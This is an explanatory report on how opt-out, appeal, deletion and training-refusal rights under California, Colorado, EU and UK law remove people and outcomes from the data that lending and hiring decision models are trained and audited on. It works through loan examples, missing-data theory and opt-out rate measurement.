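# How opt-out rights change the data that decision models learn from and are tested on

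## How people and outcomes go missing from a decision model's data

Banks, employers and landlords use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, whom to interview and whom to accept as a tenant. These decision models use recorded facts about a person to make a prediction, such as the chance that the person will repay a loan. The prediction then settles the case or strongly influences the decision. Depending on the law, a person can ask for a human to decide instead, or can forbid the company to use their data for a stated purpose. Both refusals are called *opt-out*, so it is useful to specify which one a figure covers. In this report, *stayers* are people who let the model decide, and *leavers* are people who opt out.

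The company's staff use its records of past cases to count the model's errors, compare those errors between groups, and train the next version of the model. An opt-out can remove a person from some or all of this work, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay. There is almost no direct evidence yet on opt-outs from decision models, but lenders have worried about a similar problem for decades, so a loan is the natural example.

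### One loan application

Suppose someone applies for a car loan in March. The application form and a credit file supply the *features*: income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments. The model turns them into a *score*, say a 91% chance of repaying. The lender has set a *threshold* in advance, say 85%, and approves anyone who scores above it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write this kind of rule in a general form, which for a loan reads:

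D = 1 if R(X) > t, and D = 0 otherwise, where R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X)

X stands for the features, Y for the outcome (1 if the borrower repays), R(X) for the chance of repayment given the features, t for the threshold, and D for the decision (1 for approval). The lender has only an estimate of R(X), and even with a perfect estimate, some borrowers who would repay would fall below the threshold.

Right after a lending decision, the record still lacks its *label*, the outcome that the model learns to predict. A loan's outcome takes many months to appear. According to a Federal Reserve report to Congress, the developers of VantageScore, a US credit score, took people's characteristics from credit files as of June 2003 and looked up how the accounts had fared by June 2005. The Federal Reserve's own study in that report allowed 18 months. A lender may therefore have already replaced a model by the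 time it can measure that model's errors on a given month's applicants.

Once the label arrives, analysts can compare it with the model's score. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued in April 2026, calls this outcomes analysis. If scores and outcomes keep diverging by more than a bank tolerates, the bank may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance, which is not binding and does not cover generative AI, also describes monitoring for changes in a bank's clients and in the relevance of its data. A rising number of opt-outs would count as such a change.

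A fairness audit repeats the comparison for each group. Retraining uses the same records to train the next model, so the current model's decisions affect what the next one learns. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) points out that once a decision rule is in force, new data come only from people who meet its approval criteria.

Five letters are enough to describe a record:

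| Letter | What it stands for | Values in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Features | Income, debts, missed payments and so on |
| A | Group, for fairness audits | Group A or group B |
| O | Opt-out from the model's decision | 1 for a leaver, 0 for a stayer |
| D | Decision | 1 for approval, 0 for denial |
| Y | Outcome | 1 if the applicant repays, or would repay if given the loan; 0 if not |

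The letter A does double duty, but "group A" always means one of the two groups. Everybody has a Y in this scheme, including people who never got a loan. For them Y is what would have happened had the lender said yes, and no record contains it. (Papers on credit often code default as 1, so their formulas need some care in translation.)

### Two gates

A record can show whether the model got a case right only if it contains both the model's score and the outcome, which serves as the label. The model scores a person only if they don't opt out (O = 0), and the outcome is observed only if the decision reveals it (D = 1).

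Researchers know well that a decision can determine whose outcomes are recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem *selective labels*, meaning labels that exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that an employer sees the job performance only of the candidates it hires. In medicine, the same problem was known much earlier as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that Begg and Greenes wrote about it in 1983. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish who has the disease only among patients they select for a definitive test.

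Because only approved applicants get loans, repayment data show a lender's wrongful approvals but not its wrongful denials. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to test a model on applications its human loan officers had already decided. If the officers had approved an application and the model predicted default, the repayment data showed who was right. But if they had refused one that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment to check. A similar problem arises when a model already makes the decisions. The lender loses money on the model's bad approvals and sees them as defaults, but the data contain no trace of the applicants it harmed by denying them loans they would have repaid. Testing a model on approved applicants also tends to overstate its performance,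 because they are the people it rated as least risky. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason lenders overestimate how well their scoring models work.

An applicant who opts out of a model and asks for a human still gets a decision. The Federal Reserve report separates judgmental systems, in which a loan officer or other person decides, from credit-scoring systems, in which a statistical model decides mechanically, but notes that many judgmental systems also consider a credit score. An applicant who opts out of the lender's model may therefore still have another model's score in the file. If the loan officer approves the loan, the applicant repays or defaults, and that outcome provides a label. The record lacks only the score from the model the applicant refused.

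A lender can sometimes recover a missing score, but it cannot compute the repayment history of a loan that nobody made. As D'Amour points out, a model, unlike a loan officer, can be run again on old cases. If the lender still holds the features of a person who opted out, and the law allows it, the lender can later compute the score the model would have given. This is a *shadow score*, which is not used to make a decision.

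Sometimes a person's features are missing as well as their outcome. In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) distinguish datasets that lack only the outcome for some people from datasets that lack those people's entire rows, and treat missing rows as the bigger problem. Someone who doesn't opt out and is denied normally lacks only the outcome. Someone who opts out and forbids all use of their data may lack the whole row, in which case analysts cannot see how that person was unusual.

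A larger dataset with the same gaps would not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues prove that when loan data leave out denied applicants, group error rates computed from the remaining rows stay wrong no matter how many rows there are. The analyst wants the error rate among all members of a group who share an outcome, but the data give the rate only among those the lender approved, and more data only make the estimate of that second rate more precise. The two rates are equal only if, among people of the same group and outcome, the earlier approvals were unrelated to the new model's predictions. That is unlikely when both the approvals and the predictions are based on the same features.

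### Why people are missing

Whether the missing people distort a figure depends on why they are missing. Statisticians sort the reasons into three classes, building on a 1976 paper by Rubin. Kozodoi and colleagues write these classes as formulas for loan applicants whose repayment nobody observed. The same formulas work for opt-outs if we replace the lender's decision with O and list the group A separately alongside the features.

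Opt-outs are *missing completely at random* if P(O | X, A, Y) = P(O), meaning every applicant is equally likely to opt out. It is hard to think of a real choice that works like this, but a web form fault that marked applicants as opted out purely at random would meet the condition.

The data are *missing at random* if P(O | X, A, Y) = P(O | X, A), which means that once the recorded facts are known, a person's chance of leaving has no further connection with repayment. Despite the name, that chance may vary a great deal from one person to the next. Suppose that the lender's agents read the opt-out right aloud to everyone who applies by phone, that people who apply online must find it at the foot of a page, and that the lender records the channel as a feature. Phone applicants will leave more often. But if, among applicants with the same recorded features, future repayers and future defaulters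 leave at the same rate, then those who stay can stand in for those who leave.

If the equation fails, so that P(O | X, A, Y) ≠ P(O | X, A), the opt-outs are *missing not at random*. Repayment happens too late to affect the choice to opt out, so the two are linked through something that the applicant knows and the file omits. For example, someone whose missed payments all date from a hospital stay might opt out to explain this to a human, and might also be a better risk than the file suggests. In that case, people who opt out repay more often than people with the same features who don't. The opposite could also happen, if people who expect trouble repaying opt out in the hope of persuading a loan officer.

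An analyst can rarely tell from the records alone which of these explanations is true, because the facts that would settle it were not recorded. For denials, a lender can at least check its own rules. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that the labels of denied applicants are missing at random if the score alone decided and the lender kept every feature behind it. The labels are missing not at random if staff sometimes overrode the score because of a court judgment that is not among the features. The lender has no such rules to check for opt-outs, because each applicant decides for their own reasons. Opt-outs are easier to handle in one respect, because they usually leave at least a few applicants of each kind in the data, while a strict threshold removes every label below it.

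Goel and colleagues draw a similar distinction using different reasoning. If an automated rule that uses only recorded features caused the gaps, and group membership has no direct effect on repayment, an analyst can recover the chance of repayment given the features, but not the mix of people who applied. If a human caused the gaps by acting on unrecorded facts that directly affect the outcome, the analyst can recover neither. An applicant's choice to opt out seems closer to the human case. They also note that if people with low values of some feature are the ones who withhold it, no method can recover the feature's distribution in the population.

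Whether opt-outs leave data missing at random depends on which variables the analysis includes. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress this in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, and they want analysts to defend the assumption by describing the mechanism that produces the gaps. If the column recording whether people applied by phone or online is deleted, the same opt-outs can leave data missing not at random, provided that phone applicants also repay at a different rate. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, privacy rules can have this effect when they remove a feature that an earlier scoring model used. Including more columns is not always safer. In data from a Stockholm health survey, Mathur and colleagues concluded that the analysis should leave income out because including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

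The formulas above describe the easier situation, in which only one thing is missing. Lee, Carlin and colleagues (2023), in *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables*, warn that when several variables have gaps, missing at random is a stricter condition than most people realise and is hard to judge from knowledge of the subject. A leaver whose features and outcome are both missing is such a case. They advise drawing a diagram of what causes each gap and then asking whether the figure one wants can still be recovered. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that specialists had used the term for two different conditions. The weaker condition concerns only the gaps that occurred, and the stronger concerns every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. A lender that runs the same report every quarter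 needs the stronger condition if the method is to be sound each time.

### Ten thousand people who would repay

Suppose 10,000 loan applicants would all repay if they got the loan, so Y = 1 for each. Some opt out of the model's decision.

| | Would repay | Opt out | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 400 | 7,600 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Both groups | 10,000 | 900 | 9,100 |

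One in twenty applicants from group A leaves, and one in four from group B. A real lender could not draw up this table, because it doesn't know in advance who would repay and never finds out whether the people it denies would have. The example includes this information so that readers can see the errors. It leaves out applicants who would default, because it is concerned with the *wrongful-denial rate*, the share of applicants the model denies among those who would have repaid.

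Whether the 900 leavers matter depends on the *target population*, the people a figure is meant to describe. If the lender reports the wrongful-denial rate among people whose cases the model decides, the 9,100 stayers are the whole target population and nobody is missing. If the figure is meant to describe all applicants, 900 people are missing, and more than half of them come from the smaller group. In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between the study population, whose data went into a model, and the target population, on whom doctors will use it. The two can differ when patients volunteer for a study, or when researchers lose touch with some of them before the outcome is known. A lender's stayers select themselves much as volunteers do, and next year's stayers may be different people.

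So for any figure the lender reports, we need to ask when the absence of those 900 people from the data makes it wrong, and for whom.

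## Finding out what each opt-out right removes from the records

In the example above, the lender's figures left out the 900 leavers entirely. In practice, how much of a person's record is removed depends on what they asked for and which law they asked under. Before estimating any error, an analyst should therefore list which data remain after each kind of request the company accepts.

### Five kinds of request

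An *advance refusal* is an instruction to the company, given before the decision, not to let the model decide. An *appeal* is a request for a human to reconsider the model's decision. A person who makes a *training refusal* accepts the model's decision but forbids the company to build models with their record. A *deletion request* is a request for the company to erase the person's data. A person can also *withhold a field*, such as race, and otherwise apply as normal. Only an advance refusal gives someone O = 1 in the notation above, but the others can also leave data missing.

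| Request | Does the company keep the features? | Does the model compute a score? | Does the company later see an outcome? | May the company train on the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance refusal | Yes, since the human who decides needs them | Probably not in California; possibly in the EU | If the human approves | Depends on the law; California has no separate ban |
| Appeal | Yes, perhaps with new facts from the applicant | Yes, before the appeal | If the final decision is approval | Usually |
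| Training refusal | Yes | Yes | If the lender approves | No |
| Deletion request | Only what an exception allows | Perhaps, but the company may have to erase it | If the loan exists and the lender still needs the account data | Not with the erased data |
| Withheld field | All but that field | If the model can run without the field | If the lender approves | Yes, without the field |

A deletion request can remove only part of a person's record. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define it as a request to delete information that the business collected from the consumer. That includes the income an applicant typed into a form, but apparently not the missed payments a credit bureau supplied. The underlying statute also exempts some data, such as data the business needs to complete a transaction, so borrowers can't erase a loan they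 are still repaying. Deleting a record also doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

Withholding a field does the least damage if only the auditors use it. The person's score and outcome stay in the records, so the person still counts towards the overall error rate but drops out of the comparison between groups. California's regulations classify racial or ethnic origin as sensitive personal information, and people can ask a business to limit its use of such information even after they have supplied it.

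### What counts as an automated decision in California

From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for certain decisions in California must follow the new rules. These rules apply only to businesses that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) already covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the CCPA covers a business that meets any one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

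A technology is an ADMT if it processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially replace" means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who clicks "accept" on whatever the model recommends would not count as involved.

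The original proposal also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to focus on higher-risk uses and make the rules simpler to follow. Some commenters objected that a company could now escape the rules by adding a token human. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the reviewer must really analyse the output, which includes spending the necessary time on it. It is not yet known how strictly the agency will enforce this. If a lender has a properly involved human in every case, applicants have no right under these rules to refuse the model, so the lender's data can include a score for every applicant.

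The rules cover *significant decisions*, meaning those that provide or deny someone any of the following:

- financial or lending services
- housing
- education
- jobs, contract work or pay
- healthcare

Advertising doesn't count, and neither does refusing someone a home only because it is already taken. The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from an earlier version of the list.

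Lending is on the list, but many loans will be exempt. The CCPA exempts personal information that is subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs the data financial institutions hold about their personal customers. That exemption would normally cover the car loan application in the running example. California's right will matter more to employers and landlords, and to lenders whose data the federal act doesn't cover, such as some that lend to sole traders for business purposes. The car loan is still a useful example of how data go missing, but a lender should check whether the exemption applies before designing anything around the California rules.

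### When a business can offer an appeal instead

A business doesn't have to offer an advance refusal if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the model's output and must consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal. The appeal itself must be easy to make. This exception is open to any business that makes significant decisions with an ADMT, and it changes the data a great deal. If the lender in the earlier example offered an advance refusal, 900 of the 10,000 good borrowers would have no score. If it offered appeals instead, all 10,000 would have one, and some of those the model denied would ask a human to look again. (What those appeals reveal about the model's errors is a question for the section on measuring error rates.)

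Employers and colleges also do not have to offer an opt-out for hiring or admission if they use the technology solely to assess how well the person would perform at work or in the course. The technology must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. Neither exception covers promotion, demotion or dismissal, so for those an employer must offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

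These conditions are slightly circular, because an employer can deny applicants an opt-out only if its model works and doesn't discriminate, but it needs reliable error figures to know whether that is true. The draft would have required the employer to evaluate the model and adopt policies to ensure both. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the final version drops those steps to make the exception easier to use, and requires only that the model meet the standard. An employer that skips the evaluation therefore relies on the exception without knowing whether its model qualifies. An employer that uses the exception has no opt-outs to distort its evaluation, but it still never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

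### Training is no longer part of the opt-out

California's draft rules of November 2024 treated training automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as a separate use, with its own notices and opt-out provisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains that the final rules' article on automated decisions covers only the use of ADMT to make a significant decision, and it lists the training provisions it deleted from the sections on scope, notices, opt-outs and access. A Californian who accepts a model's decision therefore has no separate right under these rules to keep their record out of the next model's training data. A company can still promise such a right.

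A business must still carry out a risk assessment before using personal information to train an ADMT for significant decisions. More generally, it may use personal information only for purposes that fit what people reasonably expected when they supplied it, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with that context. In the regulations' examples, using customers' data to repair errors in a service they requested has a strong link to their expectations, while using cloud-storage customers' data to develop unrelated facial recognition has a weak one. Retraining a loan model on loan applications looks closer to the repair example for applicants who did not opt out. It is harder to say what applicants expect after telling the lender not to use the model on their case.

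### Whether a business may compute shadow scores

Several methods for correcting error rates need a shadow score for each leaver. California's regulations don't mention shadow scores, so a lender must work from the general wording of section 7221. If someone opts out before the model has processed their data, the business "must not initiate processing of the consumer's personal information using that ADMT". If they opt out later, it must stop such processing as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days. To compute a shadow score, the lender would run the leaver's features through the model they opted out of, which is processing with that ADMT even if nobody looks at the result. On this reading, a lender may not compute shadow scores for anyone who has opted out.

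A lender could argue instead that its model isn't acting as an ADMT when it scores a leaver for testing. The regulations define ADMT by what it does, and a score that nobody uses doesn't replace anyone's judgement. The right is to opt out of the use of ADMT "to make a significant decision". The California Privacy Protection Agency also told commenters that its requirements apply only to technology used to make significant decisions without human involvement.

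This argument seems weaker. The model is an ADMT because it decides the stayers' cases, and it would be odd if it stopped being one whenever a business ran a leaver's file through it. The ban also applies to processing, which is broader than deciding. The California Privacy Protection Agency is also unlikely to approve of new scores, given how it explained its own edits. Its draft said that a business must neither use nor retain information the technology had previously processed. The agency deleted that sentence as unnecessary because a business that stops processing "already cannot use nor retain that information".

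Taken literally, though, the remark would require a lender to throw away the application of anyone who opted out late, just when a loan officer needed it. A more workable interpretation is that the lender may not keep or use the information for the model. Even this would put in doubt any score the model had computed before the person opted out. No court has settled the matter, because the right has not yet taken effect. Until one does, a business should assume that it can't compute shadow scores for Californians who opt out and that it may have to delete their old ones.

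A lender may be able to lawfully obtain scores for some people who opt out. When a person asks to opt out, a business may let them allow specific uses of ADMT, provided it also offers a single option to refuse all uses. The lender might ask to use the model to score the person for testing only, while a human makes the decision. The regulations don't discuss such an offer, so the lender would need legal advice. It would also have to ask at the time of the request, because after an opt-out it must generally wait at least 12 months before asking the person to consent to that technology again. The people who agreed would be volunteers, who may not resemble the others who opted out.

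The phrase "that ADMT" also leaves unclear whether a lender may test or train a model on the records of people who opted out. A new model that has never decided a case may not count as an ADMT yet, so a lender might be able to test it on these people's old files, subject to the purpose limits. But if the new model is an update of the one the person refused, a regulator could well treat them as the same technology. Most training methods compute a prediction for every record and then adjust the model to reduce the errors, so a strict reading of the ban on processing could also prohibit training on these records, even though the agency removed training as a separate ground for opting out. It is safer to leave these records out of training and study the effect of their absence.

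### Colorado's right comes after the decision

Colorado's SB 26-189 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces an earlier AI act that never came into force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave that start date.

The law covers more models than California's rules do. It can apply to a model that guides or assists a decision, as long as the model's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Covered decisions include those about insurance and essential government services, and small organisations and nonprofits must comply too. Human involvement in a decision doesn't exempt the model. Creditors get some special accommodations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so a lender needs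 to check which duties apply to it.

SB 26-189 gives people their main rights only after an adverse outcome, such as a denial or materially worse terms. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes an explanation within 30 days and rights to correct wrong data and request meaningful human review. The law doesn't let people refuse in advance, although the separate Colorado Privacy Act lets them opt out of some profiling. So a model that operates under SB 26-189 alone will normally have scored everyone, and the gaps in its data will mostly be missing outcomes.

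A company must offer human review only where this is commercially reasonable, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, so whether a case gets a review can depend on the company's judgement as well as the applicant's wishes. If the company keeps records only of the reviews it carried out, it can't later distinguish the people who never asked for one from those it turned away.

Corrections can also leave a score that no longer matches its features. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Colorado law lets people correct inaccurate personal data but not scores or predictions. Suppose a lender corrects an applicant's income and overwrites the old figure. The file then pairs the new income with a score the model computed from the old one, which will mislead an analyst who trains or tests on that row. The lender should rescore the applicant if they are still going through the process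 that uses the model, or at least record which version of the data produced the score.

### The EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a general ban, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision, so a European lender that relies on either will see appeals from people it has already scored. Someone who declines to consent, however, resembles a Californian who opts out in advance.

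The court's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 extended the article to scores that one company sells to another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates people's chances of meeting their payments, argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So if a leaver's case goes to a loan officer who relies heavily on a bought-in credit score, a file marked "human decision" may still contain an automated decision under EU law, and an analyst would be wrong to treat it as free of any model's influence.

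A shadow score is easier to justify legally in the EU than in California. Article 22 restricts decisions, and a score that nobody uses isn't part of one. But computing the score is still profiling, so the lender needs a lawful basis and must tell people the purpose. If the basis is the lender's legitimate interests, Article 21 lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The lender must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The same article gives Europeans a conditional right to refuse the use of their data for training, which California's rules lack. If the lender relies on consent instead, people can simply withdraw it.

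Such a refusal often leads to erasure under Article 17. People can have their data erased if they withdraw the consent the company relied on, if their objection succeeds, or if the company no longer needs the data. Unlike California's deletion right, Article 17 covers data from any source, including a credit bureau. The company can keep data it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, but that doesn't entitle it to keep using that data to train or test a model.

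In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would recast the article as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for lenders to score everyone first and offer human review afterwards. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, so a lender should check which text is in force before relying on the change.

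The UK has already moved in this direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful bases, but they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. As under Colorado's law, an analyst should expect complete scores and ongoing appeals. The rights to object and to erasure remain and can still remove records later.

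### What to log for each case

California requires businesses to keep a record of each privacy request for at least 24 months. The regulations forbid using these records for any purpose except reviewing and improving compliance, so a lender can't join them to its loan data to study who opted out. The period is also short, given how long loan outcomes take to appear. The case file is a better source, because the lender has to note there that a human must decide in order to honour the request. The lender can tell applicants in its privacy notices that it will use this note to check its models, but the note must then satisfy the same limits on purpose as any other personal information.

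Businesses must also publish yearly counts of the opt-out requests they received, complied with and denied if they buy, sell, share or otherwise handle the data of at least 10 million consumers a year for commercial purposes. The counts for 2027 are due by 1 July 2028. They won't include appeals, and the rules don't require a breakdown by group, so they can't replace a company's own records.

For each case, the company should log the following, so far as its lawyers confirm that it may:

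- **The request.** Which of the five kinds it was, which decisions or uses it covered, and whether the company granted it.
- **The dates.** When the person saw the notice, made the request and got a decision. If a score existed, its date shows whether it came before the request.
- **The channel and the notice.** Whether the person applied online or by phone, and which version of the notice they saw. Without these, opt-outs that were missing at random may no longer be.
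- **The features.** Their values at the time of the decision, with any correction marked, and any extra facts that only the human saw.
- **The score.** The model version that produced it and whether the human saw it, or the reason no score exists. If the law requires the company to erase a score, it should record only that one is absent.
- **The decision.** Who made it, and whether they relied on another company's score.
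- **The outcome.** The result and the date the company observed it, or the reason there is none: the lender said no, the applicant walked away, or the loan is still too young.
- **The group.** Where the information came from, or whether it is blank because the person withheld it or because nobody asked.
- **The permitted uses.** Whether the company may use the record for measuring errors, for fairness audits and for training, each marked separately.

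California doesn't let a business demand more information than it needs to carry out an opt-out, so the business can't make people give a reason or state their race before it honours the request. For people whose data it has deleted, the business should keep only a monthly count by channel that it can't trace back to anyone. This count shows how many rows are missing, which is the minimum an analyst needs to know.

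## Measuring who opts out

With a log like this, a company can count its leavers and see how their files differ from the stayers' files. But it can't tell from the log whether a leaver would have turned out differently from a stayer with the same file. The nearest evidence comes from experiments, mostly in hiring, and none tested quite the right that California's rules create. Nobody seems to have published yet how often people opt out when a model decides by default on a loan, a job or a home.

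### Opt-out rates

An opt-out rate is the number of leavers divided by the number of people who had the choice. People whose cases fell under an exception never had the choice, so they don't belong in the denominator. People who read the notice and then abandoned the application had the choice, but nobody decided their case, so they are neither leavers nor stayers. The lender should count them separately, because the hiring experiments below suggest there could be many of them. Since people can opt out weeks after applying, each month's rate should count only opt-outs made within a fixed period after the application, such as 60 days. Otherwise the rates for the latest months will look too low.

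Suppose that 2,500 people who would default applied alongside the 10,000 good borrowers in the running example, and that the log shows this:

| | Applied online | Of these, opted out | Applied by phone | Of these, opted out | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 410 | 5% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 10 | 1,500 | 615 | 25% |

In total, 1,125 applicants (9%) opted out. Group B opted out at five times the rate of group A, but within each channel the two groups' rates were the same, at 1% online and 41% by phone. As in the earlier example, the lender's agents read the opt-out right aloud only over the phone, and most of group B applies by phone.

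Groups can opt out at different rates even if they feel the same way about the model. The lender could narrow this gap by making the online notice easier to find, which would raise group A's rate. Whatever the reason for the gap, a quarter of group B is missing from the model's records.

Opt-out rates for small groups are very uncertain. With 2,500 people in group B, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the group had only 40 people, the margin would be about 13 points. People who did not disclose their group need a separate row, because they may opt out at a different rate from everyone else.

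### Comparing the files

The next step is to compare leavers with stayers on each recorded feature. A convenient measure is the *standardised difference*:

d = (average for leavers − average for stayers) / s

To compare a feature between people who opt out and people who stay, subtract the stayers' average from the leavers' average and divide by s, the feature's typical spread. The result is d, and s is usually the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. If leavers earn $46,000 on average, stayers earn $52,000, and s is $24,000, then d is −0.25. Analysts often look more closely at a feature when d is above 0.1 or below −0.1. This measure is more useful than a significance test, which will flag differences too small to matter in a large file and miss large differences in a small one.

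It's also worth plotting the whole distribution of a feature, because averages can hide differences. If the leavers are a mix of very rich and very poor applicants, their average income could match the stayers'. The lender should use the features as they stood before anyone opted out, because a loan officer may add facts to a leaver's file after an opt-out, and comparing that fuller file with a stayer's would show differences that the opt-out itself created.

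### A model of the chance of opting out

Comparing one feature at a time misses combinations, such as phone applicants with a recent bankruptcy. To find these, the lender can fit a model that predicts O, the opt-out, from everything else. A common choice is logistic regression:

P(O = 1 | X, A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are the features, the group, the channel and the version of the notice. The b's are weights, which the fitting procedure sets so that the predicted chance of leaving is high for people who left and low for people who stayed. The chance of staying is one minus the chance of leaving. Statisticians call a chance of this kind a propensity score. The model needs no repayment data, so the lender can fit it as soon as the cut-off for opting out has passed.

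The lender should hold back some records to check the model. Among people for whom the model predicts a 20% chance of leaving, about 20% should have left. The analyst can then sort everyone by their chance of staying, divide them into bands, and count the stayers in each band.

The bands to worry about are those where hardly anyone stays. Suppose 60 phone applicants had a recent bankruptcy and 58 of them opted out. The model then decided only two such cases. Weighting to correct the figures, which a later section covers, would make each of those two applicants represent 30 people. If all 60 had opted out, no weighting of the applicants who stayed could represent them without a guess about how similar they are to other applicants.

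It helps to find out why a band is empty. A branch may advise everyone with a bankruptcy to ask for a human, in which case another year of data will have the same gap. Or there may have been only a handful of such people, and more will eventually stay. Very flexible models sometimes predict chances close to zero only because they have fitted noise, so the analyst should check the raw counts before drawing conclusions.

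If the features barely predict who leaves, people may be leaving more or less at random, or for reasons that aren't in the data. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) give an example from a recruitment platform. They advertised a junior software job, received 34,493 applications, and randomly chose some applicants to complete a 30–40 minute AI interview before a recruiter would consider them. About 75% of those invited never completed it. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender all predicted who dropped out, but together they explained less than 1% of the variation.

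The people who dropped out nevertheless differed from those who didn't. Five months later, 16% of them reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who failed the interview and 23% of those who passed. Since even the people who failed were more likely to report a new job than those who dropped out, Aka and colleagues suspect that the dropouts were looking for work less keenly. LinkedIn profiles are a rough measure of employment, but an analyst who saw only the fit of the dropout model could easily have concluded that the two groups didn't differ in any way that mattered.

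### Why the records can't reveal hidden selection

In group B, 1,500 people applied by phone, of whom 615 left and 885 stayed. For simplicity, we assume that their files are identical. We also assume, in the lender's favor, that it approved all 885 stayers and so knows that 708 repaid and 177 defaulted. Each row below describes one possibility for the leavers, and each would produce exactly these records.

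| Leavers who would repay | Leavers who would default | Chance of staying for those who would repay | Chance of staying for those who would default | Stay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 492 | 123 | 59% | 59% | 1.00 |
| 585 | 30 | 55% | 86% | 0.64 |
| 369 | 246 | 66% | 42% | 1.57 |

The *stay ratio* in the last column is, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of staying for those who would repay divided by that chance for those who would default:

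stay ratio = P(O = 0 | X, A, Y = 1) / P(O = 0 | X, A, Y = 0)

A ratio of 1 means that the opt-outs are missing at random. A ratio below 1 means that good borrowers are more likely to leave than bad ones with the same file, and a ratio above 1 means that they are less likely to. A model that predicts opting out would give all 1,500 people a 41% chance of leaving in every row. A better algorithm or ten times as many applicants wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because the rows differ only in the outcomes of people the decision model never decided on.

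The repayment rate among applicants who opt out and whom loan officers then approve is worth measuring, but it may be a poor guide to how likely applicants who opt out are to repay in general. The officers chose whom to approve, perhaps because of something an applicant told them, so a high rate might reflect their judgement.

### When applicants could choose an AI interviewer

The largest experiment in which people could choose between an AI and a human took place in the Philippines in 2025. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that recruits for entry-level customer service jobs and randomised 67,056 eligible applications: 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 69% among in-person applicants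 and 82% among remote applicants.

The 22% who chose a human interviewer would be a poor forecast of an opt-out rate. The AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the AI told applicants so at the start. Neither option was a default that people had to opt out of. The page that offered the choice also made the AI sound more convenient, because applicants could schedule its call whenever they liked but had to fit a human interview around the recruiter's availability. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked, and asked which interviewer they preferred.

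Under California's rules, people have to make an effort to refuse, which would probably push the rate below 22%. But they would be refusing a model that decides their case without a human, and more people may object to that than to an AI that asks questions. It's hard to guess which effect is larger.

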